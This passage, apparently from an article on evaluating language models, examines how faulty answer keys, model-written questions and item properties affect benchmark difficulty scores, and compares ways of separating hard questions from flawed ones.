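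| Model | Whole test, original | Whole test, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Not every question outside the 668 accepted ones had a bad key, since many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation, which has no effect on scores. The models' score gains allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 on the whole test, which fits if the changed questions make up about 26 percent of the test. The same calculation gives 26 percent for four other models, and 24 and 29 percent for the remaining two. These figures are close to what FutureHouse found in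 chemistry and biology.

By that estimate, about a third of GPT-5.2's original failures were on questions whose text or answer was later corrected. The model still failed almost half of these questions after the correction, so errors in the answer key don't explain every failure on a flawed question.

The models in the table kept the same order, but the gaps between them shifted. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 7.1 points on the original test and 4.9 on the corrected one. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 scored higher.

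The corrected questions also look easier than the rest of the exam. GPT-5.2 solved 52 percent of them and about 40 percent of the others, a figure inferred from its overall score. For Grok 4.1 Fast the figures are 43 and 24 percent. Many of these questions may never have been very hard, and may have passed the original screening only because the models' correct answers didn't match the key. Or the corrections may lean towards answers that models tend to give, since Zhai and colleagues let models propose repairs after reading earlier model responses, although experts made the final choice. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

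In September 2026 the exam's makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2 percent on it, which leaves 198 failures. If 3 percent of the answer keys were still wrong, these errors would account for up to 30 of those failures, and that share would rise as models improved.

### When models write the tests

Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, measured how validity and difficulty interact when language models are the question writers. They started from four existing tests, covering computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (working out what other people know and believe). With versions in English and Chinese, and with and without pictures, this made nine variants. For each one:

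1. A program summarises the existing test as a list of its topics, typical terms and constraints.
2. Each question writer produces about 300 new questions from the summary. It has quotas for topics, formats, five levels of difficulty (from simple recall to long chains of reasoning) and the share of questions with adversarial intent, meaning that they target a likely mistake.
3. A panel of ten models answers all the questions. A program marks the answers by direct comparison where it can, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marks the other 22 percent.
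4. Automatic checks and a model acting as quality judge remove questions that are ambiguous, badly posed or wrongly keyed.

Six models wrote questions throughout. For computer science in English, two more models also wrote questions, and the panel grew to twelve. Together, the eight models wrote 16,669 questions, of which 14,893 passed the checks.

The harder the question that the quota called for, the less likely it was to survive.

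| Requested | Questions written | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty level 1 | 2,272 | 4% |
| Difficulty level 2 | 4,072 | 6% |
| Difficulty level 3 | 5,350 | 11% |
| Difficulty level 4 | 3,421 | 16% |
| Difficulty level 5 | 1,554 | 20% |
| Ordinary intent | 12,620 | 8% |
| Adversarial intent | 4,038 | 19% |

Two things could exaggerate this pattern. First, harder questions may more often be open-ended, and the checks removed 15 percent of open-ended questions but only 6 percent of multiple-choice questions with one correct option. Second, the quality judge saw a sample of the panel's answers, so it may have marked some sound questions as faulty because the panel did badly on them.

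Zheng and colleagues list the correlation between requested and measured difficulty as one of their measures but do not report its value. Their other results suggest that requesting a difficulty level had limited effect. Three in ten questions were meant for the top two levels, yet the panel got between 81 and 86 percent of the automatically marked questions right, whichever model had written them.

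The researchers compared the accuracy of the stronger panel members on ordinary and adversarial questions from the same writer. The drop on adversarial questions varied widely between writers and subjects. It was 62.1 points for Qwen3-Next's Chinese theory-of-mind questions. A drop that large could mean that the adversarial questions were excellent or that the checks missed a batch of wrong answer keys. Qwen3-Next had the highest share of removed questions overall, so its answer keys should be rechecked before the drop is considered a success.

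#### What the two correlations are worth

Zheng and colleagues measured discrimination by the correlation between getting a question right and doing well on the rest of the test. The table gives each writer's average.

| Question writer | Removed | Average discrimination of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
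| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-Next | 14.1% | 0.189 |

The two columns have a correlation of about −0.62, which the researchers take as a sign that many tests seem hard because their questions are invalid. The derivation above makes this plausible, but with only six writers, a correlation this strong would turn up by chance about one time in five. Without GPT-5 mini, it shrinks to −0.15. The order of the writers also changes from subject to subject. On computer science in Chinese, Qwen3-Next had the best discrimination of the six, at 0.434, and Llama 4 Maverick lost 24 percent of its questions.

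The other rank correlation, between a model's skill at answering questions and its skill at writing tests, is 0.37. The researchers score test writing by rewarding discrimination and subtracting for invalid questions. They conclude that writing tests is a partly separate ability. With six models, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so 0.37 is compatible with either no relationship or quite a strong one.

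#### Rankings and human checks

A generated test can also go wrong by ranking the models differently from other tests. The researchers compared the panel's ranking on each writer's questions with a reference ranking using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that the two rankings place in the same order minus the share they reverse. Ten models make 45 pairs, so 36 agreements and 9 reversals give a τ of 0.6. In some of the nine variants, but not all, the rankings were stable whichever model wrote the questions.

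Models gained little from taking a test written by a model of the same family. On the English computer-science questions, the largest effect was a disadvantage for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered 79 percent of its own questions correctly and 88 percent of the other models' questions.

Two people examined 146 of the generated questions, and at least one found a fatal flaw in 5 of them (3.4 percent). They gave the same verdict on 97.3 percent of the questions, but nearly all of these were questions neither objected to. The figures imply that they agreed on only one of the five flaws. Their ambiguity ratings agreed less than expected by chance. The true rate of fatal flaws could therefore easily be 1 percent or 8 percent, and by the earlier formula that difference matters a great deal once a model gets most of the questions right.

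### Putting difficulty into words

A question can get a high difficulty estimate from item response theory because its answer key is wrong or because it requires a long calculation, and the estimate doesn't show which. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) built a program that looks for the reasons questions are difficult. They used the Rasch model to estimate the difficulty of every question in three tests from the past results of thousands of language models. The tests were GSM8K, which consists of school word problems, a set of logic puzzles, and WinoGrande, where models fill in a blank with the right person or thing.

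Gemini 3.1 Pro then received easy and hard questions side by side, with their answer keys, and suggested what made the hard ones harder. Each time, it received either five pairs or twenty hard and twenty easy questions. A second model checked which questions fitted each suggestion, and a statistical procedure kept the suggestions that best predicted difficulty on held-out questions. Including easy questions avoids the weakness in the work by Fu and colleagues, where any common topic might have looked like a cause of failure.

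The table lists some of the leading explanations. The last column converts the extra difficulty into a solve rate for a model that would have a 90 percent chance of correctly answering a typical question without the property.

| Property | Test | Share of questions | Extra difficulty | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer key contains an error | School problems | 1% | 3.70 | 18% |
| The solver must work out a rate, ratio or percentage | School problems | 9% | 2.04 | 54% |
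| Each step uses the result of an earlier one | School problems | 51% | 1.50 | 67% |
| The solver must put at least five things in order | Logic puzzles | 24% | 1.43 | 68% |
| The reasoning has an unstated middle step | WinoGrande | 26% | 0.92 | 78% |

A wrong answer key made questions harder than anything else on the list did. That estimate comes from only a handful of questions, but it is far too large to be due to chance, and it matches what the formula predicts for a test that most models find easy. The other explanations mostly concern the work the solver has to do. They support counting steps, as Cheng and colleagues did, but also indicate that some kinds of step are harder than others.

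Together, the explanations accounted for 37 percent of the variation in difficulty among new school problems, 58 percent among logic puzzles and 9 percent among WinoGrande questions. WinoGrande's makers had used AFLite to remove questions whose answers a simple classifier could predict, so there may have been few patterns left to find.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether the properties cause the difficulty. A language model edited questions to add or remove one property at a time, and 16 or 17 smaller models answered both versions. In one problem, Mishka buys shorts, pants and shoes, and the edit adds shirts, so the solver must track four kinds of item. Edits meant to make school problems harder lowered average accuracy from 45 to 30 percent, and edits meant to make them easier raised it from 26 to 58 percent. The logic puzzles gave similar results.

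These results are better evidence than a correlation, but the edits did not perfectly isolate the feature being tested. Adding shirts also adds a multiplication, so the effect may come from the extra step rather than the number of items. Because a language model checked the edited questions, some of the added difficulty could come from new mistakes. Models might also score better on the easier versions partly because the rewriting replaced a wrong answer key.

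### Telling hard questions from faulty ones

A tester with a list of failed questions has several ways to sort them.

Reviewing by hand the questions that every model fails focuses effort where faults are most common. The French volunteers re-examined only 6 percent of their test. HARDEN instead discards every question the model always fails, which takes less work. A similar rule, applied to the questions that nearly the whole panel failed on the French test, would have removed 149 sound questions along with 41 faulty ones.

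Review is limited by what the reviewers know. Experts left 28 percent of Humanity's Last Exam unresolved. Review can also be unfair if the tester checks only one model's failures. Suppose the answer key is wrong, model A happens to match it, and model B answers correctly. If the tester reviews only A's failures, this question is not checked, so A keeps a point it didn't earn and B stays marked wrong. To prevent this, the tester needs to review every model's failures.

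A second answer key comes from a person or program that answers the question without seeing the first key. In the example of 40 failures, 30 faulty and 10 sound, suppose the second solver can answer half of the sound questions and never repeats the first key's mistakes. It will then confirm 5 questions and disagree with the first key on 35. Dropping those 35 removes every faulty question, but it also removes half of the sound ones and leaves only questions the second solver can answer. Asking an expert to settle the 35 disagreements would save the other 5 sound questions, but would cost much more per question.

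The second solver also has to make different mistakes from the first. Several answers from one model, like the three that form Ask-E's answer key, can all contain the same error. A model's stated confidence is another clue, and is even easier to obtain. When Zhai and colleagues repaired questions with faulty wording, the models' average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points. That difference may help in choosing which questions to review first, but it is too small to show that a single question is faulty.

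**Discrimination**, the correlation between models' overall strength and their success on a question, can expose a wrong answer key without anyone knowing the right answer. If strong models fail a question more often than weak ones do, the key may be wrong. In BenchBench, 7 to 12 percent of each writer's questions showed this pattern. But the measure needs many test-takers. With a panel of ten, the standard error for one question is about 0.33, larger than the average discrimination for any of the six writers, so many sound questions will look bad by chance. Even a much larger panel doesn't help with a question every model fails, because the results don't differ between strong and weak models.

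Testing models that were not used to select the questions shows whether the questions are hard only for the models that were. In *ARCH-B*, Parikh and García del Castillo y López (2026) used this check on a test of recognising the same building in photographs and drawings. Four models screened 2,200 generated four-option questions. Two researchers then reviewed the 1,013 questions that no more than two of the models had answered correctly, and kept 354.

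| Screening models correct | Questions before review | Questions kept | Accuracy of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 147 | 33 (22%) | 28.7% |
| 1 of 4 | 256 | 77 (30%) | 41.4% |
| 2 of 4 | 610 | 244 (40%) | 59.0% |

The researchers conclude that the questions' difficulty does not come from weaknesses specific to the four screening models, and the last column supports this conclusion. The fall in the share of questions kept also fits the idea that questions models get wrong are more likely to be faulty, though the researchers removed some questions only to balance the test.

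But a wrong key is as hard for untouched models as for any others. Accuracy on the hardest group was 28.7 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so it is little evidence of whether those 33 keys are right, and the case for them rests on the two human reviewers. Parikh and García del Castillo y López also point out that at least one of the 25 models they tested answered each question correctly. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because 25 models guessing independently among four options would all miss a given question less than once in a thousand times. It would be more useful to find a strong untouched model that repeatedly gives the recorded answer to a question the others fail.
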